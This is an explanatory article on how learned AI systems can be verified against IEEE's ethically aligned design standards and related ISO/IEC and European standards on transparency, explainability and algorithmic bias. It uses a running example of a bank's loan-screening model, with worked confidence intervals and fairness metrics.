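# Verifying that learned systems meet ethically aligned design standards

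## What is ethically aligned design, and what would count as verifying it?

Ethically aligned design is a programme of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards. It aims to turn ethical principles for "autonomous and intelligent systems", IEEE's preferred term for AI, into procedures and requirements that engineers can follow. The name was originally the title of a book-length document, which IEEE published as a draft in 2016 and as a first edition in 2019. It also refers to the standards that grew out of that document, the IEEE 7000 series, including ones on transparency (IEEE 7001) and bias (IEEE 7003).

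Many of these systems are learned systems, meaning that their behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from rules that designers wrote. A bank's model for screening loan applicants is a typical example. The bank may declare that its model treats applicants fairly, and may have followed a recognised standard while building it, but checking the declaration is a separate problem that is hard for learned systems.

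### From principles to standards

IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* on 13 December 2016 as a request for public comment. More than a hundred people from AI research, law, philosophy and policy contributed to it. They made recommendations to technologists and also wanted to propose subjects for formal standards. By then IEEE had already approved three standards projects. The first was P7000, a model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design (the P marks a standard still in preparation).

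The first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* followed in 2019. It had hundreds of contributors, and fourteen standards projects were under way. The document centres on eight General Principles. Systems should respect human rights, and their creators should treat human well-being as a main measure of success. People should keep control of their own data, which IEEE calls data agency. Creators and operators should give evidence that a system is effective and fit for its purpose. The basis of any decision should be discoverable (transparency), and every decision should have an unambiguous rationale (accountability). Creators should guard against misuse and specify the competence that operators need.

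Most of these principles state an aim without saying how to tell whether a system has met it. The fourth, effectiveness, addresses this by asking creators to define metrics that show whether a system meets its objectives, adheres to standards and stays within tolerable risk. IEEE says users, safety certifiers and regulators should have easy access to the results and to guidance on interpreting them. Creators should also be able to aggregate the metrics across deployments, so that a maker of autonomous vehicles can report on one car and on the whole fleet. Reports of measurements based on a sample should account for sampling error, for instance with a confidence interval.

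That last request is easy to skim past, and it has teeth. Suppose the bank has decided that approval rates for women and men in comparable financial circumstances may differ by at most five percentage points. It runs the model on 400 women and 400 men and finds that the model approves 62% of the women and 66% of the men. The gap is four points, inside the limit. The usual 95% confidence interval for a difference between two rates is

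$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

and here it runs from about −3 to +11 points. The test is compatible with no gap at all and with a gap of twice the limit. If the observed rates stayed the same, the bank would need close to 18,000 applicants of each sex before the whole interval fitted under five points.

The law chapter of the first edition gives an example of a metric that helped people trust a technology. Lawyers in American court cases have to search huge collections of emails and files for relevant documents. By 2008 software could do much of this, but few lawyers used it, because nobody could tell a judge how well it worked. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun scoring such systems on recall, the percentage of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision, the percentage of the documents found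 that are relevant. Some systems reached 80% on both. A follow-up study by Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that two automated systems beat human reviewers, and a judge then approved the use of such software. IEEE concludes that a well-established measure can do much to build trust on its own, and can make the demand for transparency less pressing.

Document search is a favourable example, though. IEEE concedes in the same chapter that there was no comparable agreement on how to measure tools that support criminal sentencing. Loan screening looks closer to sentencing than to document search, because a bank and a rejected applicant may disagree about what a fair refusal would be, whereas two lawyers will usually agree on whether an email is relevant.

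### Verification, validation and two kinds of evidence

Verification checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks whether those requirements are right for the people and purpose concerned. For the bank, verification means checking whether the gap in approval rates stays within five points. Validation means asking whether five points is the right limit and whether approval rates capture what applicants mean by fair treatment. A model can therefore meet the five-point limit and still fail validation. Assurance is the wider task of using argument and evidence to justify confidence in a claim about a system.

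The evidence comes in two kinds. Process evidence consists of records showing that an organisation carried out required steps, such as minutes of a meeting with rejected applicants or a signed list of priorities. Behavioural evidence consists of tests, measurements or proofs about what the system itself does, such as the comparison of approval rates.

Behavioural evidence varies in strength. In a chapter on embedding values in systems, IEEE calls an evaluation technique strong if it demonstrates every behaviour that the system may show across a range of scenarios. The model case is formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system will always meet a requirement. Weaker techniques test only a sample of scenarios. Evaluators should qualify their conclusions by the strength of the technique they used. The chapter recommends that designers build, specify and document systems in a way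 that permits strong verification and validation by third parties such as regulators and accident investigators. Designers are the right audience for this recommendation because an evaluator who arrives after the system is finished can do little about a design that rules out strong techniques.

### How IEEE 7000 turns a value into a requirement

All this requires a stated requirement to verify against, and IEEE 7000-2021, the standard that came out of project P7000, is a procedure for producing one. According to Spiekermann's *What to Expect From IEEE 7000* (2021), the working group answered over a thousand comments in three ballots before IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted the text in November 2022, and it is now also titled *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022).

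In a standard of this kind, "shall" marks a step that an organisation must carry out to claim conformity, "should" marks a recommendation and "may" marks a permission. Use of the standard is "wholly voluntary", and ISO/IEC/IEEE warn that conformity does not amount to compliance with any law. Legislators can give a standard legal force by citing it in a statute, and IEEE makes its standards available for that purpose. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) credits the IEEE 7000 series with bringing ethical deliberation into the design stage, whereas the EU's binding AI Act relies more on enforcement. The paper also argues that voluntary frameworks may be too weak to deal with systemic risks.

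The "shall" clauses govern what the organisation does. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) states that using the standard cannot guarantee an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people who use it. The standard does not prescribe what is ethical or give specific guidance on designing algorithms for fairness or privacy. A bank could therefore meet every requirement and still have an unfair model.

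*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) gives the most accessible account of the steps. Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the working group and Till Winkler was a member, so they are explaining and recommending their own work. Their earlier paper, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2020), set out much of the method based on the draft standard. The loan model can illustrate it.

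The bank begins with a concept of operations, a broad outline of its assumptions and intentions for how the system will run. It lists the data that flow into the model, the credit bureau that supplies some of them, the staff who see the score and the people the decisions affect. Those people include direct users, such as applicants and loan officers, and people who never use the system, such as an applicant's family or the residents of a district where credit becomes scarce. The process suits a system with a known context of use, and ISO/IEC/IEEE name generic cameras and computer chips as poorer candidates. By the same reasoning, a general-purpose language model is a poor candidate until someone gives it a specific use.

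Next the project team asks stakeholders which values are at stake. Three questions guide the sessions, one from each of three traditions in moral philosophy:

- What would be the good and bad effects if the system were in use at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do, over time, to the character of the people affected? (virtue ethics)
- Which of their own principles does it touch that the participants would want society to preserve? (duty ethics)

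If the local culture has an ethical tradition that the first three questions leave out, the team adds a fourth question drawn from it. For the loan model, the team might consider people shut out of credit under the first question, loan officers who stop using their judgement under the second, and the principle that similar cases should be treated alike under the third.

The team should not start from a ready-made list of values. Spiekermann and Winkler support this with a class exercise on a system that tracks shoppers inside a fashion store for older customers. Students who had read a list of principles that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Students who had instead gone to the store and talked to customers named helpfulness, because the customers wanted staff to find them quickly. The exercise is a nice illustration but weak evidence that lists narrow people's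 thinking, since the second group both skipped the list and visited the store.

A facilitator called a Value Lead helps sort stakeholders' remarks into core values, such as fair treatment, and value qualities, which are the concrete ways a core value can be upheld or undermined. Under fair treatment, the bank might list equal approval for applicants of equal means, a reason for every refusal, and a way to appeal. The team then fills gaps from the law and the philosophical literature, because people speaking from experience rarely mention everything that matters.

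The next step is ranking, and top management has to take part. Two of the seven criteria are whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society and whether the organisation avoids using people merely as a means. Leaders also have to be able to accept responsibility for the priorities according to their own maxims, and to consider existing ethical guidelines. The bank's directors would have to decide, under their own names, whether fair treatment takes priority over a fast decision.

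Then the team translates each pairing of a core value with a value quality into an *ethical value requirement*, an organisational or technical requirement that serves the value. Later verification depends most on this step. Spiekermann and Winkler want teams to sharpen each requirement with adjectives such as "easy" or "comprehensible for laypeople", or even with testable thresholds, though in the 2020 version thresholds are recommended, not required. A tester can measure whether a model stays within the five-point limit on approval rates, but cannot measure "The model treats comparable applicants equally" without a more specific criterion. IEEE 7000 does not specify the number or the statistic, so the bank must make both moral decisions itself and defend them at validation.

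In risk-based design, the team asks what could prevent the system from meeting each requirement. These dangers are called threats, and the measures against them are called controls. In a bank's lending model, for example, postcodes may stand in for ethnicity, or past lending decisions in the training data may pass on old prejudices. The bank's controls could include dropping the postcode, testing the model before each release, or having a person review borderline refusals. For especially important values, such as health or security, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and it documents the risk that remains.

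A document called the Value Register records all of this and links the items by number. Fair treatment might be value 1, equal approval 1.1 and the five-point limit 1.1.1, with threats and controls numbered below that. Spiekermann and Winkler recommend that the register also include the stakeholders' agreements and disagreements and the signatures of the executives who endorsed the priorities. An auditor could then trace the decision to drop postcodes back to the remark in a meeting that prompted it.

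### What happened when people tried it

In the most detailed published case, Spiekermann and Winkler took a telemedicine start-up through the draft process. The company planned to let patients talk to a general practitioner by video and then refer them to specialists whom other doctors had rated highly. Its business plan mentioned 12 values, mostly conventional ones such as efficiency and convenience. When stakeholder representatives worked through the three philosophical questions, they came up with 214 potential harms to values and 253 potential benefits. Utilitarianism produced the most ideas and virtue ethics the most original ones. The analysts needed several days to reduce the 467 items to 14 core values.

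The company's response to the result is more informative than the counts. The researchers advised the chief executive to put knowledge first and build a platform on which doctors help each other with difficult cases. He put equality first instead and chose a help desk that would send any patient to a good specialist regardless of money or insurance. A year into the project, stakeholders had warned that ranking doctors could cause rivalry and distrust among them, and that the service could not work without their support, but he did not want to hear it. He spent another year in talks with doctors' associations, which declined to cooperate, and he gave up the idea of ranking.

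The process identified the problem that later made the central feature fail, which is some evidence for the method. But this is a single case reported by the method's inventors, and we can't know whether an ordinary market study would have found the same problem. The case also shows that an organisation can follow the steps, receive the right warning and ignore it.

Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, tested the three questions on plans for a digital toy, a food-delivery app and a telemedicine system. Participants who used the ethical theories came up with more values and more kinds of values, including less obvious ones such as human contact. They also spotted and addressed potential social and ethical problems. The study examined what people thought of during planning, not how a finished product treated anyone.

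Other reports give less detail. Spiekermann and Winkler quote the chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform, who put the change in how one designs a system at "80–85%" and would use the method again. *Value based engineering*, a talk about an AI system for finding untapped talent in Africa, covers the process up to the ethical value requirements but not the design phase. In IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice*, a manager at the Austrian consultancy msg Plaut describes workshops on business software with an AI assistant for a large education provider. The consultancy involved the client's works council, and the client valued the chance to air its worries. The interview includes no measurements of the software.

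The theory behind the method explains this lack of behavioural evidence. Spiekermann and Winkler hold that it is hard to prove that a finished system has realised its values, because one user may appreciate the privacy it grants while another does not notice it. They recommend collecting narratives and experiences. They also think the engineers' verifiable effort can demonstrate that a system is ethical. One can count how many core values the design addresses, and they call the register "the objective proof of that intent".

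Proof of intent is useful. Spiekermann and Winkler point to Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the software that falsified emission figures. A signed register would shorten such a search. It also gives testers a standard to test against, since without requirement 1.1.1 they would have no basis for judging the bank's approval rates. Still, proof that the engineers tried to build an ethical system does not establish that the system is ethical. The register can show that the bank set a five-point limit, why it did so and who signed, but someone has to examine the model to learn whether it stays within that limit.

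### Why training on data makes verification harder

If programmers had written the bank's screening rules by hand, a reviewer could read them. The reviewer might find the line that refuses applicants below a certain income and ask whether it conflicts with requirement 1.1.1. A learned system has no such line. A training procedure adjusted a large set of numbers until the model's outputs matched past examples, and the decision rule is whatever those numbers jointly compute. Nobody specified that rule; the bank told the procedure to predict who repays, which is different from telling it to treat comparable applicants alike.

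The law chapter of IEEE's 2016 draft notes that systems which rely on machine learning are not pre-programmed and produce no logs of how they reached their current state. IEEE recommended that systems should always be able to show the process that led to their actions, but admitted that "this cannot be done currently". The 2019 edition adds that outside evaluators may have no access to the training data, that the algorithm may be a trade secret, and that even other software experts may be unable to verify the system because its specifications are opaque.

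IEEE calls for strong verification, but the techniques it offers for machine learning are among the weaker ones. These are testing against a set of scenarios, which is "sometimes suitable", and "red teams" who try to make the system break its norms. IEEE introduces formal proof as a technique for "less inscrutable systems", and says it needs access to the decision-making process and the reasons for each decision. Designers of learned systems can therefore satisfy the recommendation only if they find forms of proof that work on trained models or keep the learned part of the system small.

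A second difficulty is that a learned system's behavior depends on its training data. Two banks can run identical training code on different loan histories and get models that treat the same applicant differently, so reviewing the code settles very little unless the reviewer also examines the data. Test results depend on data as well. According to the law chapter, test data should accurately represent the data to which people will apply the system. A sample of last year's applicants in one city supports claims only about similar people. If the bank opens branches in a farming region, the four-point gap may not hold there.

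Each time the bank retrains the model on new repayment records, it gets a new decision rule, and the old confidence interval describes a model no longer in use. The entries in the Value Register, including the five-point limit, still apply, but the bank must repeat the test. It can easily run the new model on the same 36,000 stored applications. The result will be informative only if current applicants still resemble the earlier ones and the bank has kept the stored applications out of the new training data.

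## What do the standards require of transparency and explainability?

IEEE 7001-2021 sets requirements for the transparency of autonomous systems. It lists features that help people understand a system and grades them by how demanding they are, so an assessor can check which of them a system has. IEEE 7000, by contrast, leaves numbers such as the bank's five-point limit to the organisation, so the bank had to choose its own.

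The standard grew out of a recommendation in *Ethically Aligned Design*. According to IEEE (2022), the project began in December 2016, and the standard was approved on 8 December 2021 and is still active. It covers both robots and pure software such as chatbots. IEEE includes machine learning in its scope, along with the data sets used for training. One of IEEE's examples resembles the bank's case. A credit-scoring system makes a wrong recommendation, someone loses a loan, and without transparency it may be impossible to find out why. The standard defines what designers must be able to show, but gives no advice on how to build transparency in.

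### Definitions and stakeholder groups

The fullest open account is Winfield, Booth and colleagues' *IEEE P7001* (2021), which describes the draft of June 2020. It was written by members of the working group, which the roboticist Alan Winfield chaired. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form meaningful to the recipient. Because information from designers counts, a manual or a record of development decisions can provide transparency, as can the system's own output.

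The most demanding part of this definition is the word "honest", which Winfield and colleagues take to exclude anything false or deceptive. A system that gives users an invented reason is therefore not transparent, even if the reason is clear.

Explainability is the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making, which makes it a part of transparency. Winfield and colleagues offer working definitions of both terms because other bodies use them differently. The European Commission's expert group, for example, treats transparency as a combination of traceability, explainability and communication.

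The standard distinguishes five groups of stakeholders, because information that helps an engineer may be useless to a customer. The non-expert groups are end users and the wider public, and the expert groups are safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At the bank, the end users would be loan officers and applicants, and an investigator might be someone looking into a complaint about a series of refusals.

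### The scale from 0 to 5

Each group has its own scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the maximum achievable). The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of the time already had or could easily add. Higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some require techniques that were still research topics.

The table gives the draft's levels for two of the groups, in the abridged version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published.

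| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident, for later playback |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation | A log holds time-stamped sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
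| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function explains the robot's last action in text or speech | The log follows an existing open or industry standard and also holds high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if …?" function answers questions about hypothetical situations | The log also holds the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | The designers also give investigators tools for visualising the log |

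The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3, but the levels for users are not, so a designer may offer the simulation instead of the manual.

The published standard may be worded differently from the draft. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article by the standard's publisher, IEEE SA, confirms that the final version has the same five groups. It also mentions five levels for each group, "from minimally acceptable to stringent", whereas the draft had no fifth level for users. Anyone claiming conformity should therefore work from the published text.

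The other three scales, for the wider public, certifiers and lawyers, have quite different requirements. For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and later levels add warnings and information about the data it collects. Certifiers need, at a minimum, a technical specification and documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system. At higher levels they may get the source code and everything they need to repeat the tests, including details of what the training data contain and where they came from. That would suit the bank's regulator well, since it could establish little by reviewing the code without the data. For lawyers, every level requires evidence about process, from certified quality management through an ethical risk assessment and ethical governance to complete audit trails.

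The order of the two upper user levels makes sense for robots but less so for the loan model. If someone asks a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?", its designers need a way to work out its response to an event that has not happened. If an applicant asks whether the bank would have approved her with €300 more a month, the bank can change one number and run the model again, which gives an exact answer for that version of the model. "Why did you refuse me?" is harder to answer, because every input may have affected the result and someone has to choose which to give as the reason.

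### Two worked examples

The scale has two uses. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels an existing system reaches. A System Transparency Specification, written before or during the design of a new system, sets the levels that system should reach. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with a fictional product.

RoboTED is a teddy bear with a Wi-Fi connection, a cloud-based chatbot and cameras for eyes, which let it recognise faces. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cared for them, and that hackers might break into it. The bear also had no data log, which would have made it almost impossible to investigate an accident. The transparency assessment is of a hypothetical later version, to which the maker has added a log.

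The other product is a cleaning robot for hospitals and care homes from nextVac, a company that already sells vacuum robots to households. The company visits healthcare sites, talks to staff and cleaning contractors, and writes a transparency specification. It then designs the product and assesses the ethical risks. It repeats the cycle until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

| Stakeholder group | RoboTED: levels reached | nextVac: levels required |
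|---|---|---|
| End users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Wider public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

Each entry comes with its evidence or rationale. RoboTED reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has passed a European safety standard for electric toys and because descriptions of the system and its validation are available. The nextVac robot needs level 3 for certifiers, so the company must also supply a high-level simulation of it.

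The nextVac example is the more useful of the two because the company has to justify the transparency features it omits. It leaves out "why" and "what if" functions because lights and sounds can indicate all of the cleaner's few behaviours. It leaves out logged reasons because the behaviours are few and the cleaner will not learn. This second argument implies that learned systems most need logged reasons, though their designers will find them hardest to provide. The bank can easily log an application, the model version, the score and the refusal, but it needs a trustworthy method of extracting a reason before it can log one.

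Level 1 for users requires a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances. The manual in the RoboTED example covers how to play with the bear, the risks of addiction and over-trust, protection against hackers and the deletion of personal data. These are useful, but they don't describe the robot's behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone could write such a description for a toy that holds conversations. Winfield and colleagues award the level anyway. Perhaps the requirement's full wording allows this, but a stricter assessor could reasonably refuse to award it.

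### How far the levels are measurable

IEEE calls the levels of transparency "measurable, testable". Winfield and colleagues admit that measuring transparency might seem impossible at first, since it is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. They therefore wrote each level as a property that a system either demonstrably has or lacks, so the assessor answers yes or no.

These graded levels improve on the principle behind them, which is only that the basis of a decision should always be discoverable. Assessors should usually agree on whether a robot has a data log, even if they disagree about whether a decision is discoverable. The result is still a checklist, though, and its numbers are only ranks. Level 4 is not twice as transparent as level 2, and RoboTED's 2 for investigators is not comparable to its 2 for lawyers, so an average over the groups would be meaningless.

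The draft sets a low threshold for compliance, which a system meets if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. The bank could qualify by giving its loan officers a decent manual, even if applicants and regulators learned nothing. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance "would be misleading" and that an organisation should report its level for every group. The yes-or-no checks establish only which level a system has reached, so deciding whether that level is enough takes a separate judgement. For this, Winfield and colleagues want an ethical risk assessment to determine how much transparency each system needs, and they refer readers to the British standard BS 8611 for a method.

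The most serious gap is that the published outline of level 3 does not include a test of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually produced the decision. Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but its "why" function gives low income as the reason. An assessor who presses the button gets a clear explanation of the decision, which is what level 3 requires. The explanation is false, so it does not meet the definition of transparency, but the assessor cannot discover this without testing its faithfulness.

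The checks also don't measure whether applicants understand the explanations, although this would be fairly easy to do. The bank could show a hundred applicants its explanations, describe some new cases, and count how often they predict the model's decision. Under the definition, information must be meaningful to the person who gets it, but the levels in the outline don't set a score for such a test.

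There is also little evidence that assessors would agree in practice. Winfield and colleagues base their case for objective assessment on the wording of the definitions. Both examples are fictional, and they report no trial in which independent assessors scored the same real system.

### The limits that the working group concedes

Winfield and colleagues describe most of the difficulties they had in deciding what to require. Because the field was young, they found it hard to judge what was practical, and deep neural networks made this harder. They were unsure whether a raw log is enough or whether people need an explanation that puts the log in context, since an explanation is an interpretation and can introduce errors. They also ask whether a system is transparent if we can inspect every part of it but still not understand what the parts do together. They could not always foresee why a group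 would want the information, which made it hard to define compliance.

Transparency can also do harm. In an experiment by Kaur and colleagues (2020), explanation tools made people over-confident in a model. Transparency can also weaken security and conflict with privacy. If RoboTED explained all its actions, some explanations might reveal personal information about the child who owns it.

The standard also does not specify in detail how to implement any of the features, and several of its higher levels depended on techniques that were not ready for use. Examples are the "why" and "what if" functions and the more advanced verification of systems that learn.

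Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing learned systems against such a scale is especially valuable when it exposes gaps in a machine learning system, and that the standard lets people be "rigorously transparent about transparency". This is a good argument where the gap is a missing feature. A bank that reports level 0 for its applicants tells them something true and useful. The argument is less convincing where a feature is present but its output is wrong, because the assessment then records a success.

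That second situation has become easier to get into since 2021. Winfield and colleagues considered "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics. Any designer can now attach a language model that answers both kinds of question fluently, so having these functions is weaker evidence than it was when the working group wrote the levels.

### What ISO and IEC add

ISO and IEC have split the subject between two documents. ISO/IEC 12792, which came out in November 2025, deals with transparency. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the European edition of the same text, issued by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It is a taxonomy, an organised list of the information that someone might disclose about an AI system, and it has four parts:

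- **Context:** effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumers' needs.
- **System:** intended purposes, limitations, uses that the maker advises against, logging, and how the maker verified and validated the system.
- **Model:** the type of technology, the procedure for building the model, the data and the computational cost.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, how someone prepared them, and their known biases.

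The parts are modular, so if the bank built its screening tool on another company's general-purpose model, it could refer to that company's documentation for the model and write its own account of the whole system.

This list gives the bank more detail than anything in the IEEE levels, but it sets no minimum. CEN-CENELEC states that disclosure will sometimes be inappropriate, for instance when source code is proprietary or a contract forbids naming the funder of a data set. Organisations may weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each item and decide how much transparency they need. The underlying definition is also looser than IEEE's. It calls for appropriate information to reach the relevant stakeholders but does not mention honesty or causes.

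ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. It defines explainability as a property that lets a given audience understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. Unlike IEEE, ISO/IEC treats explainability as separate from transparency. The specification surveys explainability methods, from error analysis to models that people can read directly, and discusses what developers, users, auditors and regulators each want from an explanation.

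Its most useful contribution is to distinguish a *rationale* from a *justification*. A rationale is the information the system based its decision on. A justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. If the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, the postcode is the rationale. If her income would also have been enough reason to refuse her, "your income was too low" is a justification.

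ISO/IEC counts the expression of either one as an explanation. It also accepts that an explanation for end users may favour comprehension and control "over faithfulness to the inner-workings of the system". The motive is sensible, since a loan applicant can do something about her income or the size of the loan, and a list of internal weights would not help her. But the bank could then give her an explanation based on income that meets ISO/IEC's definition and falls short of IEEE's, which requires information relevant to the causes. The simplest remedy would be to specify a rationale in the bank's requirement, or at least to make the bank label each explanation as one or the other.

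ISO/IEC also defines a quantity that a tester could measure. *Behavioural accuracy* is the match between the decisions that an explanation leads people to expect and the decisions that the system makes. The definition has no formula, but for $n$ applications a natural one is

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[e(x_i) = f(x_i)\right]$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's decision on application $x_i$, $e(x_i)$ is the decision that the explanation implies, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. The bank could require that $A$ be at least 0.95. That would be a checkable requirement, and a stricter one than the presence of a "why" button.

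An explanation that matches the model's decisions does not settle whether it is a rationale. The model might, for example, refuse everyone from certain postcodes and approve everyone else. If 95% of applicants in those postcodes earn less than €2,000 a month and 95% of applicants elsewhere earn more, the explanation "we refuse people who earn less than €2,000" matches 95% of the decisions, even though the model never used income.

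IEEE covers explanation methods in a separate document, IEEE 2894-2024, a guide to an architectural framework for explainable AI. IEEE uses the term "guide" for documents that suggest approaches but set no requirements, so an assessor cannot pass or fail a system against this one.

### The European drafts

CEN and CENELEC are also drafting a series of European standards, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229), to support the EU's AI Act. The series could carry more legal weight than the other documents, because once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, anyone who follows that standard is presumed to meet the law.

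Sources give conflicting part numbers for the series because the committee reorganised it during 2026. In February, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. In March, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), an entry from the Serbian standards institute, combined transparency and human oversight in part 3. The Luxembourg government's July data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), lists logging as part 1, transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3. Accuracy is now part 4, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The July numbering is the one to use, but the German record for part 2, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still has the old title about accuracy above an abstract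 about transparency.

The work is also late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that the two bodies took exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026. The draft on logging went to national members for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry lists publication for May 2027. The German draft edition of the transparency part is dated January 2027. CEN-CENELEC says the transparency part contains requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market, but this description is too general to show what a provider would have to disclose.

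CEN's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, is more specific. It requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. An event may be a change in inputs, prediction accuracy, security status or data quality, or the failure of an expected change to occur. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk, notice substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release. A companion standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still in development in July 2026.

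For the AI Act's logging rule, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must allow an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This would help with the bank's retraining problem, because an investigator could determine which version of the model had handled an application. The definition does not mention reasons for individual decisions, so it does not reach IEEE's level 4 for investigators.

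How much the provider must log depends on the harm that could result. For each hazardous situation, the provider must consider, among other things, whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The bank might have to keep them for years, since a pattern of unfair refusals may become visible only after thousands of decisions.

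## What do the standards require of fairness?

The published standards on bias require an organisation to examine its system for unfairness and justify how it does so, but they do not specify which measure of unfairness a bank or an employer should use. That choice can decide the result, because the same model can pass one reasonable measure and fail another. When groups differ in how often they repay loans, better engineering will rarely remove this conflict.

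### Wanted and unwanted bias

IEEE's standard on fairness is IEEE 7003-2024, *Algorithmic Bias Considerations*. IEEE approved it in December 2024, published it in January 2025 and offers it for free (IEEE, 2025). Like IEEE 7000, it mainly governs what people do while they build and run a system.

IEEE wants organisations to make the most of "productive bias" and to mitigate the harmful kind. In IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, an article about the draft, the working group's vice-chair Christopher Clifton gives the example of a shop that offers its customers a credit card. Most people would have no problem with the shop's algorithm being biased against people who cannot pay, but a bias against men or women would be unwanted. An algorithm with no bias of any kind would have to decide at random.

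Ansgar Koene, a former chair of the group, suggests a way to identify unwanted bias. If differences in a system's output can't be traced to differences in the input that are relevant to the task, the bias is probably unwanted. This test works well for a loan applicant's first name, which has no bearing on whether she can repay, but less well for her postcode, which may help predict repayment and may also stand in for ethnicity. The bank still has to decide whether the gain in accuracy justifies using the postcode.

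The central record is the *bias profile*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes it as documenting all considerations about bias from the system's first design to its decommissioning. The bank would begin with what it wants the model to do, who will use it and whom its decisions will affect. Gerlinde Weger, who chairs the working group, adds that people have several attributes at once. A bank that compares women with men, and then one ethnic group with another, can miss a problem that affects only the women of one ethnic group.

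On data, the working group gives the example of facial recognition, which was least accurate for young Black women, and points out that developers often train such systems on photographs of white men. The standard therefore covers criteria for selecting data sets, including those used to check for bias. It also covers the limits within which the creators designed and validated the system, and what users should expect of it. The bank might tell its loan officers that it validated the model only for consumer loans in cities, and that a low score reflects what happened with similar applicants but doesn't show why.

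To assess risk, the bank has to know where unwanted bias could enter, and the working group names three places. Developers may choose a bad target, as when software for managing workers maximises their output and ignores their health. The system may perform worse for some groups than for others. Users may also act on the output in a biased way, for instance by accepting a result because it confirms what they already believed. The bank then uses the profile to decide whether to repair the model or stop using it. Many organisations evaluate a system only once, so the working group wants them to repeat the process regularly, especially while the system is in operation, and whenever they move it to a new context.

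The bank eventually has to choose a fairness metric and a threshold. It should record both in the profile, with its reasons, because the standard is meant to let creators "define, measure and communicate" how a system uses bias (IEEE, 2025). IEEE prescribes neither. The working group explains that the same bias can be fair in one situation and unfair in another. For example, an app that helps women manage their health should be biased towards women, but a hiring model should not be biased towards men.

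This is a good argument against one limit for every system, but a weaker one against a single limit for consumer credit, where the context is much the same from bank to bank. If one bank allows a gap of five points and another allows fifteen, and both have written down their reasons, an auditor has little basis in the standard for passing the first and failing the second.

### Five definitions of fairness

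Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 500 | 300 |
| – of whom approved | 400 | 240 |
| Applicants who would not repay | 500 | 700 |
| – of whom approved | 100 | 140 |
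| Approval rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 63% |

Researchers have proposed many definitions of fairness. In the formulas below, $\hat{Y}=1$ means the model approves an applicant, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $G$ is the applicant's group.

*Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The model fails this definition because its rates are 50% and 38%, a ratio of 0.76. In hiring, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so by that rule of thumb the bank would need to justify the gap. The bank's own five-point limit is a narrower version of this definition. It compares only women and men in comparable financial circumstances, so a model could meet it and still show a large gap overall.

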